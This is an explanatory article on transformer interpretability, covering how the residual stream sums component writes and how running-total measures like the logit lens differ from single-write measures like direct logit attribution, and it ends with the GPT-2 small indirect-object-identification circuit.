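# Running totals and component attribution in transformers: finding the layer that writes a decision

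## How a transformer adds up its answer, and two ways to measure it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. Software then uses those scores to pick a continuation. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often starts by asking which part of the network made one answer score higher than another. These answers might be names, option letters in a quiz or the first words of a refusal. The question is easier to study than it sounds because a transformer builds its scores by addition. Researchers can measure either the running total or a single term in the sum, and the two measurements can lead to quite different conclusions about where in the network a decision arises.

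### The parts

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. Some transformers also add a second vector for the token's position in the text.

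The result is the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. The network carries these vectors from the first layer to the last and changes them only by adding to them. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with two sublayers, an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from the current and earlier token positions into the current one, giving more weight to positions that better match a query computed from the current one. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding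 matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Much of the current vocabulary for this picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every block reads from it and writes back to it by adding a vector. A component's *write* is the vector it adds, where a component can be a whole attention block, a whole MLP block, one head or one neuron.

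### The sum

Fix one token position, usually the last. Let $h_0$ be the embedding there, $h_l$ the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ the write of that layer's attention block and $m_l$ the write of its MLP block. Then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l .$$

The order inside a layer matters for how the model computes the writes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the rule out in two steps: the attention block works from $h_{l-1}$, and the MLP block works from $h_{l-1} + a_l$, so the MLP already has the same layer's attention write in its input. (Each block also normalises its input before using it.) Substituting the rule into itself for all $L$ layers gives

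$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

For GPT-2 small that is 25 vectors: the embedding, twelve attention writes and twelve MLP writes. Nothing in it is approximate.

To turn this into a statement about a decision, one needs a readout direction $u$. If the choice is between token A and token B, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their vectors in the unembedding matrix, the natural choice is $u = w_A - w_B$. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the dot product $u \cdot h_L$ is then the logit difference, A's score minus B's, and it splits along with the sum:

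$$u \cdot h_L = u \cdot h_0 + \sum_{l} u \cdot a_l + \sum_{l} u \cdot m_l .$$

The final logit difference equals the embedding's share plus one term per component. A positive term favours A and a negative one favours B. The difference is a better target than either logit alone because it has an absolute scale, being the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. A single logit has no such scale because, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

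The terms split further. Programmers usually implement an attention block by stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one output matrix, which hides the fact that the heads act separately. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so $a_l = \sum_h a_{l,h}$. A head's write is in turn a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. That makes it possible to ask how much a particular earlier token contributed through a particular head, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up such terms over whole spans of text to compare the pull of two parts of a prompt. An MLP write splits by neuron. Each neuron $k$ has a fixed output vector $v_{l,k}$ and a varying activation $n_{l,k}$, so

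$$u \cdot m_l = \sum_k n_{l,k}\,(u \cdot v_{l,k}).$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and every one of them gets a number. (Learned bias vectors, where a model has them, make up a small separate term.)

The sum covers only one token position. If an MLP block at an earlier token retrieves a fact and a head later carries it to the last token, the fact's contribution counts toward the head in the last token's sum. That sum has no term for the MLP block at the earlier token.

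### The normalisation step

Real models put one more operation between $h_L$ and the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. Everything here apart from the division amounts to a fixed linear map plus a constant, so researchers fold it into the readout direction. Let $u$ from now on stand for that folded direction: $w_A - w_B$ multiplied entry by entry by the gain and, where the model subtracts means, with its own mean subtracted. The logit difference $D$ is then

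$$D = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(u \cdot h_0 + \sum_l u \cdot a_l + \sum_l u \cdot m_l\Big) + b ,$$

where $b$ collects the learned biases and is the same for every input.

Dividing by $\sigma$ complicates the sum, because $\sigma$ depends on $h_L$ and therefore on all the writes at once. The standard remedy is to run the model, record $\sigma$ for that input, and treat it as a constant. The terms then add up to $D$ exactly.

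Adding up exactly is a weaker property than measuring the effect of each term exactly. Suppose one write contributes $s$ to a bracket that totals $S$. Its frozen score is $s/\sigma$. Now delete that write from $h_L$, leave all the others as they were, and let the model normalise afresh with the new scale $\sigma'$. The logit difference falls by

$$\frac{s}{\sigma} + (S - s)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big).$$

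The frozen score misses the second term, which grows with everything else in the stream.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the frozen score with the true direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The frozen score missed the true effect by 49% of that effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned a copy of the model to run without layer normalisation, the gap was zero, as the algebra requires. Their target was the logit of the correct next token. The error should be smaller for the difference between two close candidates, because $S$ is smaller, but an error as large as 49% is a reason not to read much into small gaps between component scores. In the extreme case, a write only lengthens the stream. *READ* (2026) notes, in work on video models, that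 such a write changes no logit but still gets a nonzero score.

### Running totals and single writes

The first of the two measurements is the running total, $u \cdot h_l$: how far the accumulated stream points towards answer A after layer $l$. The second is the single write, $u \cdot a_l$ or $u \cdot m_l$. On paper they hold the same information, because

$$u \cdot h_l - u \cdot h_{l-1} = u \cdot a_l + u \cdot m_l ,$$

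and anyone who records the total before and after each sublayer can get the writes back by subtraction.

The subtraction only works if the running total is a plain dot product at one fixed scale, and most running totals that researchers plot are something else. The best known is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to $h_l$, taken from the middle of the network, to produce a full set of logits for every layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction assuming nothing more enters the stream. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) reproduces code containing a small demonstration from TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for this kind of work. A tiny eight-layer model trained on children's stories gets the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". At the embedding,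 4,442 vocabulary tokens outrank " road". After six layers only 78 do, after seven 387 do, and after the eighth 6 do. The last layer therefore helped " road" a great deal relative to its rivals, but the ranks don't show whether this came from the attention block or the MLP block, or how large the contribution was.

For the logit lens, TransformerLens recomputes the normalisation at each layer from that layer's own state, but it scores single writes with the one scale recorded at the end of the run. A step between two points on a logit-lens curve therefore includes both the new writes and a rescaling of all the old ones. Converting the logits into probabilities or ranks changes the curve's shape again, which is part of why running totals tend to level off.

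The logit lens also assumes that the middle of the network uses the same directions as the end. It often does, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions on some models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and that even where it seems to work, features may have different directions at different depths. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer (a matrix and an offset) and applies it before unembedding. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a related method that derives each layer's correction from the average sensitivity of the top of the network to that layer. Probes don't use the unembedding. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from $h_l$, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A linear probe learns its own $u$. All of these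 tools measure the accumulated stream.

Direct logit attribution measures one component's write by projecting it onto $u$ at the frozen scale, which gives exactly that component's term in the formula for $D$. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), direct logit attribution finds the components that write the answer, while the logit lens finds where the answer becomes visible. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a variant that runs the model on two matched prompts and projects the difference between the same block's two writes. This cancels whatever the prompts have in common, so a write that looked like noise can become readable.

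Interventions can also measure either the running total or a single write. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then looking at how the output changes. Patching all of $h_l$ at some position swaps everything that has accumulated there up to layer $l$, so it measures the running total. Patching only $a_l$ or only $m_l$ swaps a single write. Ablation is a version of patching that removes a write by replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs. The ablation effect is the resulting change in the output, including the effects of anything later layers do differently once the write is gone. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested several metrics and ways of corrupting the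 input on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Linear in the writes, and in nothing else

The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final state is linear in the writes, each of which enters the sum with a weight of one, but that this doesn't make the transformer nearly linear, because each write is a nonlinear function of the writes before it. If you add a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$, the final state will not simply be the old one plus $v$, because every block after $q$ now has a different input and produces a different write. The note adds that a network with no residual connections is also linear in this sense, with a weight of one on the last layer's output and zero on all the others. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a logit-lens reading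 in the middle of the network means anything, so experiments have to establish that it does. The decomposition of $D$ is still a valid account of what the writes in one particular run added up to, but it doesn't show what would have happened had one of them been different.

### Readable, written, needed

An imaginary case helps separate three questions that are easy to confuse. A model has to complete a sentence about a French landmark with the name of a city. In layer 5, at the landmark's token, an MLP block writes information that means roughly "in Paris", in a form that only other parts of the network can use. In layer 9, at the last token, an attention head reads this information and writes a vector that points strongly towards the token " Paris".

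A probe measures where the information can be read. A probe on the landmark's token will find the city at layer 5 and probably at every later layer, because what a component adds to the stream stays there unless a later one cancels it. High accuracy at layer 8 therefore doesn't mean that layer 8 did anything. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between the internal state and the label.

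Measured along the readout direction $u$ for " Paris", the head in layer 9 wrote the answer, and direct logit attribution at the last token will give it a high score. The MLP block in layer 5 scores zero because it wrote to another position, and its write did not point along $u$ anyway.

In this example, the output depends on both the MLP block and the head. Ablating the MLP block leaves the head with nothing to copy, and the score for " Paris" drops. Wendler (2024) expresses this algebraically in *Direct logit attribution*. If $a$ is what a head writes to the stream, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ is everything that later blocks add once $a$ is in the stream, then the logits, leaving out normalisation, are $W_U a + W_U R(a)$. Direct logit attribution measures the first term, while an ablation affects both, so the two methods can disagree. A component with no direct score may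 be essential, as the MLP block is here, and the model may not need a component with a high score if later blocks make up for its loss.

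## Why running totals look smooth and level off

A running total plotted against depth tends to stay low for several layers, climb, and then flatten out. The same curve appears when two or three components write nearly all of the decision, and some of them may do so well inside the plateau. The curve alone therefore doesn't establish that the decision formed gradually or was complete where the plateau begins. Its shape comes partly from the choice of metric and partly from the arithmetic of sums.

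### Eight layers and one decision

Suppose an eight-layer model chooses between answers A and B, and its embedding favours neither. We ignore normalisation, so the writes sum directly to the logit difference $D$. The value $p$ below is the probability of A when A and B are the only options, $p = 1/(1+e^{-D})$.

| Layer | Net write | Running total | Probability of A | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
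| 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.550 | +0.050 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | +0.073 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | +0.109 |
| 4 | +4.0 | 5.0 | 0.993 | +0.262 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 0.996 | +0.003 |
| 6 | +3.0 | 8.5 | 0.9998 | +0.004 |
| 7 | −1.5 | 7.0 | 0.9991 | −0.0007 |
| 8 | +1.0 | 8.0 | 0.9997 | +0.0006 |

Layers 4 and 6 together wrote 7.0 of the final total of 8.0. Both stand out as steps in the running total, but only layer 4 stands out on the probability curve. Layer 6 moves the probability by 0.004, while layer 3, with a write one sixth as large, moves it by 0.109. The slope of the probability curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and has dropped to 0.004 by the time layer 6 writes. How much a write moves the probability therefore depends on the writes before it. If layers 4 and 6 swapped writes, layer 4's +4.0 would move the probability by only 0.011.

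Accuracy hides even more, because it records only whether the right answer leads. A is already ahead by 0.2 after layer 1, so accuracy would be 100% from the first layer to the last. Over many prompts, accuracy is the share of totals above zero, so it changes only when writes move a prompt's total across zero. AUC, a common score for probes, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Once the two groups no longer overlap, AUC is 1, and later writes can push the groups ten times further apart without changing it. Probe accuracy often plateaus for the same reason.

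Another popular metric, the fraction recovered, divides each total by the final one. Because this is linear, it keeps the relative sizes of the layers' contributions. The fraction is 0.625 after layer 4, 1.0625 after layer 6 and 0.875 after layer 7. If the researcher caps it at 1, the cap hides part of what layer 6 wrote and part of what layer 7 removed.

A small change in a bounded metric near its limit is not evidence of a small write, but bounded metrics are still useful for some purposes. Someone who only wants to know which answer the model will give can stop at layer 4. Even then, the later writes may matter, since layer 6 cuts B's chance from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 5,000.

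A researcher can recover each layer's net write from some of these curves. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives it exactly (8.5 − 5.5 = 3.0). A two-way probability on a single prompt also works if the researcher saved enough digits, because $D = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Three decimals are too few here because layer 6's value rounds to 1.000. Neither a mean probability over many prompts nor accuracy can be inverted this way.

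Subtracting the running totals before and after a layer gives only the layer's net contribution, which doesn't show how much each block wrote. Suppose layer 7's attention block wrote +2.5 and its MLP block wrote −4.0. The MLP write is as large as layer 4's entire contribution, but the total falls by only 1.5 because the attention write partly cancels it. An extra reading between the two blocks would show the total rising from 8.5 to 11.0 and then falling to 7.0. No such reading exists between attention heads, because the model adds all the heads of a block at once. If one head wrote +6.0 and another wrote −3.5, their sum would be the same +2.5, and only a projection of each head's own write would separate them.

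### Averages turn steps into ramps

Most published curves are averages over tens or thousands of prompts, and an average can rise gradually when no single prompt does.

Suppose one layer of a ten-layer model writes the whole decision, +10, on each prompt, and that layer varies between prompts, with all ten equally likely. Each prompt's running total is then a single vertical step, but the mean total after layer $l$ is $10 \times l/10 = l$, a straight line. Averaging the component scores also hides the step, because every layer's mean score is +1. A model whose ten layers each write +1 on every prompt would produce the same mean curve and the same mean scores.

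The distribution of each layer's scores over prompts clearly separates the two models. In the first, a given layer scores 0 on nine prompts out of ten and +10 on the tenth, which is a standard deviation of 3. In the second, it always scores +1. The largest single write makes up 100% of the decision on each prompt in the first model and 10% in the second. Aligning the individual curves at their largest step before averaging also helps. Using medians instead of means would be misleading, because the median total in the first model is 0 up to layer 4 and 10 from layer 6, as if one middle layer wrote the decision on every prompt.

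Real prompts differ in the layer at which their answers become readable. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Microsoft researchers Curth, Lawrence and colleagues generated short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The model has to chain between two and ten family relations to find the one missing word. When the researchers applied the logit lens at the last token, several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, started to get short chains right several layers before long ones. Pooling all the stories would therefore give a curve that climbs more gradually than the curve for any one chain length. The curve for each chain length is itself an average over 100 stories, so it can't show how abrupt the change is within one story.

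### Neighbouring layers look alike by construction

Some researchers compare whole states instead of projecting them onto a readout direction. They record the stream after two layers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is usually very high for neighbouring layers of a trained transformer, but this does not by itself show that the later layer did little.

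Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds a write of the same length $s$, at right angles to all the others. For $l < m$, the states $h_l$ and $h_m$ have exactly the first $l$ writes in common, so their dot product is $l s^2$. Their lengths are $s\sqrt{l}$ and $s\sqrt{m}$, which gives

$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{l s^2}{s\sqrt{l}\; s\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}} .$$

The running totals after layers 20 and 21 have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{20/21} = 0.976$, but only because both contain the writes of layers 1 to 20. Layer 21's own write is as long as any other and orthogonal to all of them. The similarity between neighbouring totals also rises smoothly with depth, from 0.71 for layers 1 and 2 to more than 0.95 from layer 10 onwards, although every layer in this model adds a write of the same length.

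Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used this kind of accumulation as a baseline for real models. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each of sixteen language models, averaged the states over the tokens of each passage, and compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same passages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and doesn't change if an arrangement is rotated or uniformly rescaled. If the writes are uncorrelated across layers and vary over passages in the same way, the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ (with $i<j$) is $i/j$, the square of the cosine in the calculation above.

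Let $c_{ij}$ be the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. Effective depth turns all of these into one number for a model with $L$ layers. The paper groups the pairs by how far apart they are, but its formula simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}} ,$$

which is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer's perfect match with itself. If no two layers resembled each other, the result would be $L$. If all of them were the same up to rotation and scale, it would be 1. For a stream that accumulates uncorrelated writes, the matches of layers with themselves add up to $L$ and all the other pairs to $2\sum_{i<j} \frac{i}{j} = \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$. The effective depth is then

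$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which stays below 2 no matter how many layers there are. A 32-layer network in which every layer writes something new would score 1.94. Without the baseline, a reader might think that thirty of its layers were idle.

Fifteen of the sixteen models came out below the baseline, so their states are even more alike than accumulation requires. Six of the results from Gahtan and colleagues show the range:

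| Model | Layers | Baseline | Measured effective depth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | −18% |

Gemma-3-12B is the exception because a few very long vectors distort its score. When every token's vector is scaled to the same length before averaging, its score also drops below the baseline.

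To find the source of the shortfall, Gahtan and colleagues made the baseline more realistic in steps. When they gave it each model's real write sizes and starting state, all sixteen models still fell below it, by 17% to 77%. When they also added the measured similarity between writes at different layers, every model came out above it. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from different layers writing similar vectors.

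That finding about the writes is real, but it accounts for only a small part of the score. Networks with random weights have nearly the same effective depth as trained ones. As a share of the layer count, OLMo-2-7B scores 0.037 when trained and 0.036 with random weights, and the largest difference among the nine pairs tested was 0.018. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower share do better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. I would not read much into that, because there are only five models and the better ones tend to have more layers, which lowers the share because it is divided by the layer count.

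Measuring what each layer writes, instead of the running total, avoids the history that successive totals share. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) compares the outputs of MLP blocks before the model adds them to the stream, using GPT-2 Large, an image classifier and a Chinese–English translation model. All three models had runs of MLP blocks with very similar outputs, but their attention blocks showed no such pattern. Averaging a third of the image classifier's MLP blocks into one shared block and briefly retraining the model lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

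*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures an entropy that is low when a few directions account for most of the spread among a prompt's token vectors. In decoder-only language models such as Pythia, this entropy dips strongly around the middle of the network, and the dip appears mostly in the running total. When the researchers repeated the measurement after each step inside a layer, the raw attention and MLP outputs showed only mild compression, and the marked drop came after the addition to the residual stream. They interpret the addition as a kind of noise filter. A simpler possibility is that one or two enormous writes dominate the running total for many layers after they are added. Gahtan and colleagues cite work that links the mid-depth dip to extremely large activations at the first token, which fits this explanation.

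### How long the writes are and where they point

The $\sqrt{l/m}$ calculation assumed writes of equal length, but in many models they get longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in all, and both attention and MLP writes grow with it. One proposed reason is that every block normalises its input, which makes it hard to write a vector of the right length to cancel an old one exactly, so it is easier to outweigh old information by writing new information in longer vectors. In some models, though, the length of the stream falls over part of the depth.

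This growth in the residual stream changes the shape of a logit-lens curve. The lens normalises the state at each layer, so a write that accounts for 5 units of logit difference at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL accounts for only about 1 unit at layer 41, even though no component has written against it. A falling curve may therefore mean only that the rest of the stream grew.

Curth and colleagues measured the length of each layer's write relative to the stream, and the cosine between the two, in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models. In most of them, relative length falls in the later layers. The writes are nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle of the network and point increasingly along it towards the end. Csordás, Manning and Potts had reported the same trends in 2025. The main exception is Phi-1, where the trend in direction appears reversed. The plots leave out the first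 quarter of the layers and the final layer, because the writes there are so much larger that they would hide the rest.

The fall in relative length is weak evidence that later layers do less. If all writes had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the relative length at layer $l$ would be $1/\sqrt{l-1}$, which falls from 0.5 at layer 5 to 0.2 at layer 26. The change in direction is more interesting, because accumulation alone wouldn't cause it. A write that points along the stream strengthens what is already there, so perhaps the later layers of these models mostly do that. The final normalisation then divides the strengthening out.

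A late layer can change a particular decision a lot while barely changing the stream as a whole. Suppose the stream is 100 units long but has only 5 units along the readout direction, a unit vector. A write of 5 units in that direction doubles the decision's total. Yet the write is only 5% as long as the stream, and the cosine between the old stream and the new one is 0.999.

### The built-in plateau of whole-stream patching

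Activation patching of the whole stream has a plateau of its own. Take two prompts that lead to different answers, and call the runs X and Y. The researcher copies the last token's stream after layer $l$ from run X into run Y and checks how much of X's answer comes back. Curth and colleagues used the score

$$\text{Rec} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_Y}{D_X - D_Y}\right\},$$

where $D$ is the logit of X's answer minus the logit of Y's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it restored the full difference.

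At the final layer, patching the last token always gives a score of 1, whichever components wrote the answer, because the logits depend only on that token's final state and the patch has just replaced that state with X's. Curth and colleagues note that if the prompts differ in only one token, patching that token's embedding also restores the answer completely.

The shape before that point depends on attention. After a patch at layer $l$, the last token's stream comes from run X, but the other tokens' streams still come from run Y. Later attention blocks can move information about Y from those tokens into the last token's stream. The score reaches 1 and levels off once no later attention block does this, which happens when the last token has already received all the information from other tokens that affects the score.

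MLP blocks can't produce a step in the whole-stream patching curve. An MLP block reads only its own position, so if its input comes from run X, its output will be exactly what it was in run X. Patching just before the block and just after it must therefore give the same score. For example, an attention head in layer 20 might bring the relevant fact to the last token in a form that does not point along the readout direction, and an MLP block in layer 28 might then turn it into the answer. Whole-stream patching would reach full recovery at layer 20, but the projection $u \cdot h_l$ would rise at layer 28. Treating the start of the patching plateau as the place where the model wrote the answer would give a layer eight too early and credit an attention block instead of an MLP block.

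Two running totals followed opposite trends on the family stories. In several of the larger models, answers to longer chains became readable later with the logit lens. But with patching, recovery at the last token began earlier on average for longer chains. The patching trend did not appear in a repeat of the test on stories with a wider mix of relations, so it may be specific to the first set. Both trends can hold at once, because information can arrive early and take many more layers to become an answer.

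Because of the $\max$ with 0, any patch that pushes the model further towards Y's answer scores 0. If half the stories score +0.4 and half would score −0.4 without the $\max$, the average should be 0, but the formula gives 0.2. The curves also average over at most 30 stories per setting, all chosen because the model's prediction changed between the two versions. That choice is sensible, because the fraction has no meaning when $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are nearly equal, but it limits the result to prompts where the edit changed the prediction. The paper's plots of single stories, and its averages split by which relation the researchers replaced, are a better guide to whether one layer or many moved the information. Similar plateaus appear when researchers patch models that are choosing option letters or deciding between conflicting instructions.

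In almost all the models in the same study, the logit-lens probability on family words fell again in the last layers instead of ending in a plateau. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-relation stories partway through the network but finished at 10%, often because a run of underscores had become its top choice. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model's later training had not prepared it for the plain-text format. Someone who read the curve only up to its peak would overestimate the model's final accuracy.

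### Lenses that correct for changing directions

A logit-lens curve can also look flat in the early layers because the information is there in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. The tuned lens corrects for this, and because it is trained to match the model's final output, its early readings predict that output better. But if a state contains enough information to predict the final answer, the lens is trained to give that answer even when the model still has several steps to compute. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the objection that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. Curth and colleagues chose the plain logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer.

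The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports no sign of a significant effect on its results when tuned lenses replaced the logit lens on 100 yes-or-no prompts. This check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

A newer method derives its correction from the model's own sensitivity. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, and here it records how much each entry of the final stream would change after a small change in each entry of an earlier one. *Silent Alarm* (2026) gives the definition as

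$$J_l = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \ge t}{\text{mean}} \left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens multiplies $h_l$ by $J_l$ before the final normalisation and unembedding. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the result is not a forecast of the next token. *Silent Alarm* describes it as content that the model could make available to put into words later. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method still reads mainly single tokens and works best within a limited range of layers.

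The evidence that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens is mixed. In a 2026 test on GPT-2 small with 60 fresh prompts, the Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's own next token at all eleven layers tested. In the early layers it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what the lens is for. However, the test estimated $J_l$ from 30 and then 150 sequences, while the original work used roughly 1,000, and the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, so I would treat this as a failure on two small models rather than a refutation.

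In the same test, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at seven of eleven layers when all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ were set to zero. But over all 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a decent guess, so a lens that favors them can get a good rank without using any information from the state.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the opposite ordering on Minerva-7B. It looked for tokens that the model held internally but suppressed in its output, and the Jacobian lens found them on more prompts in every band of depth. The margins were small: 14 prompts against 12 in the first third of the network, 23 against 20 and 25 against 21 in the two middle bands, and 17 against 15 at the very end.

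Even a lens that worked perfectly would still read everything the stream had accumulated. Ignoring normalisation, the step between two successive Jacobian-lens readings is

$$u \cdot J_{l+1} h_{l+1} - u \cdot J_l h_l = u \cdot J_{l+1}(a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}) + u \cdot (J_{l+1} - J_l)\,h_l .$$

The first term comes from the new layer's writes. The second comes from a change in how the lens reads all the earlier layers' writes, so the curve can rise at a layer that wrote nothing relevant. Subtracting neighbouring points therefore no longer isolates a single layer's contribution as it did in the eight-layer example.

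A researcher can still use the correction to score single writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how each row of $W_U J_l$ gives the direction for one vocabulary token at layer $l$. Subtracting B's row from A's gives a readout direction for that layer, and a researcher can project a single attention or MLP write onto it instead of the whole stream. Unlike ordinary direct logit attribution, this score includes an estimate of what later layers do with the write. But the estimate comes from small changes averaged over many prompts, so it may be poor for a large write on an unusual prompt.

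## Completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 small

A model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does it. Their account involves 26 attention heads and became the standard example of a circuit, a set of components that together produce one behaviour.

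They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 first names, each a single token. In every prompt, the first clause has two names and the second repeats one of them, the subject. The right answer is the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and the right name was ahead in 99.3% of cases. Because accuracy is so close to 100%, the logit difference is much more informative. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports the logit difference for the same reason. Its model, EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, gets 99.9% of these prompts right, with a logit difference of 5.26.

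The logit difference compares only the two names, so decomposing it can explain why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it produces a name at all. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of just 49%, since words like "the" and "them" can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token.

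### Four levels of detail on eight prompts

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook, repeats part of the analysis on four sentences, each used in two versions. For example, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" also appears with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely, and ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across prompts. Averaging over both versions cancels any constant advantage for one name. The bias in the final normalisation, for example, raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's on every prompt.

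In papers on GPT-2 small, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so the layers run from 0 to 11 and layer 9 is the tenth.

The coarsest measurement is the running total at the last token. The notebook uses the final normalisation scale to score every point, so the difference between two points is exactly what the model wrote between them. The total shows no ability to do the task before layer 7. Almost all of the rise comes at layer 9, after which the total falls to its final value of 3.55. A plot of accuracy would probably show a plateau instead of that fall.

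The difference across each layer is its net write. The net write is strongly positive for layer 9 and negative for layers 10 and 11, so the last two layers reduce the lead that layer 9 built.

Splitting each layer into its two blocks shows that attention does nearly all the direct writing. The attention block in layer 9 raises the total, and those in layers 10 and 11 lower it. The notebook attributes attention's large role to the task, which mostly requires moving a name from one place to another. But the model still needs its MLP blocks. When Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, only removing the first had much effect, reversing the sign of the logit difference. Removing all the others together also made the logit difference negative, at −1.1. The notebook tentatively suggests that the first MLP block extends the embedding, and that later layers read its output in place of the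 raw token vectors.

Only a few individual heads have large scores. Head 9.9 writes +2.99, and the only other large positive score is from 9.6. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 write strongly against the right name. Layer 10's block is negative as a whole, even though head 10.0 writes for the right name.

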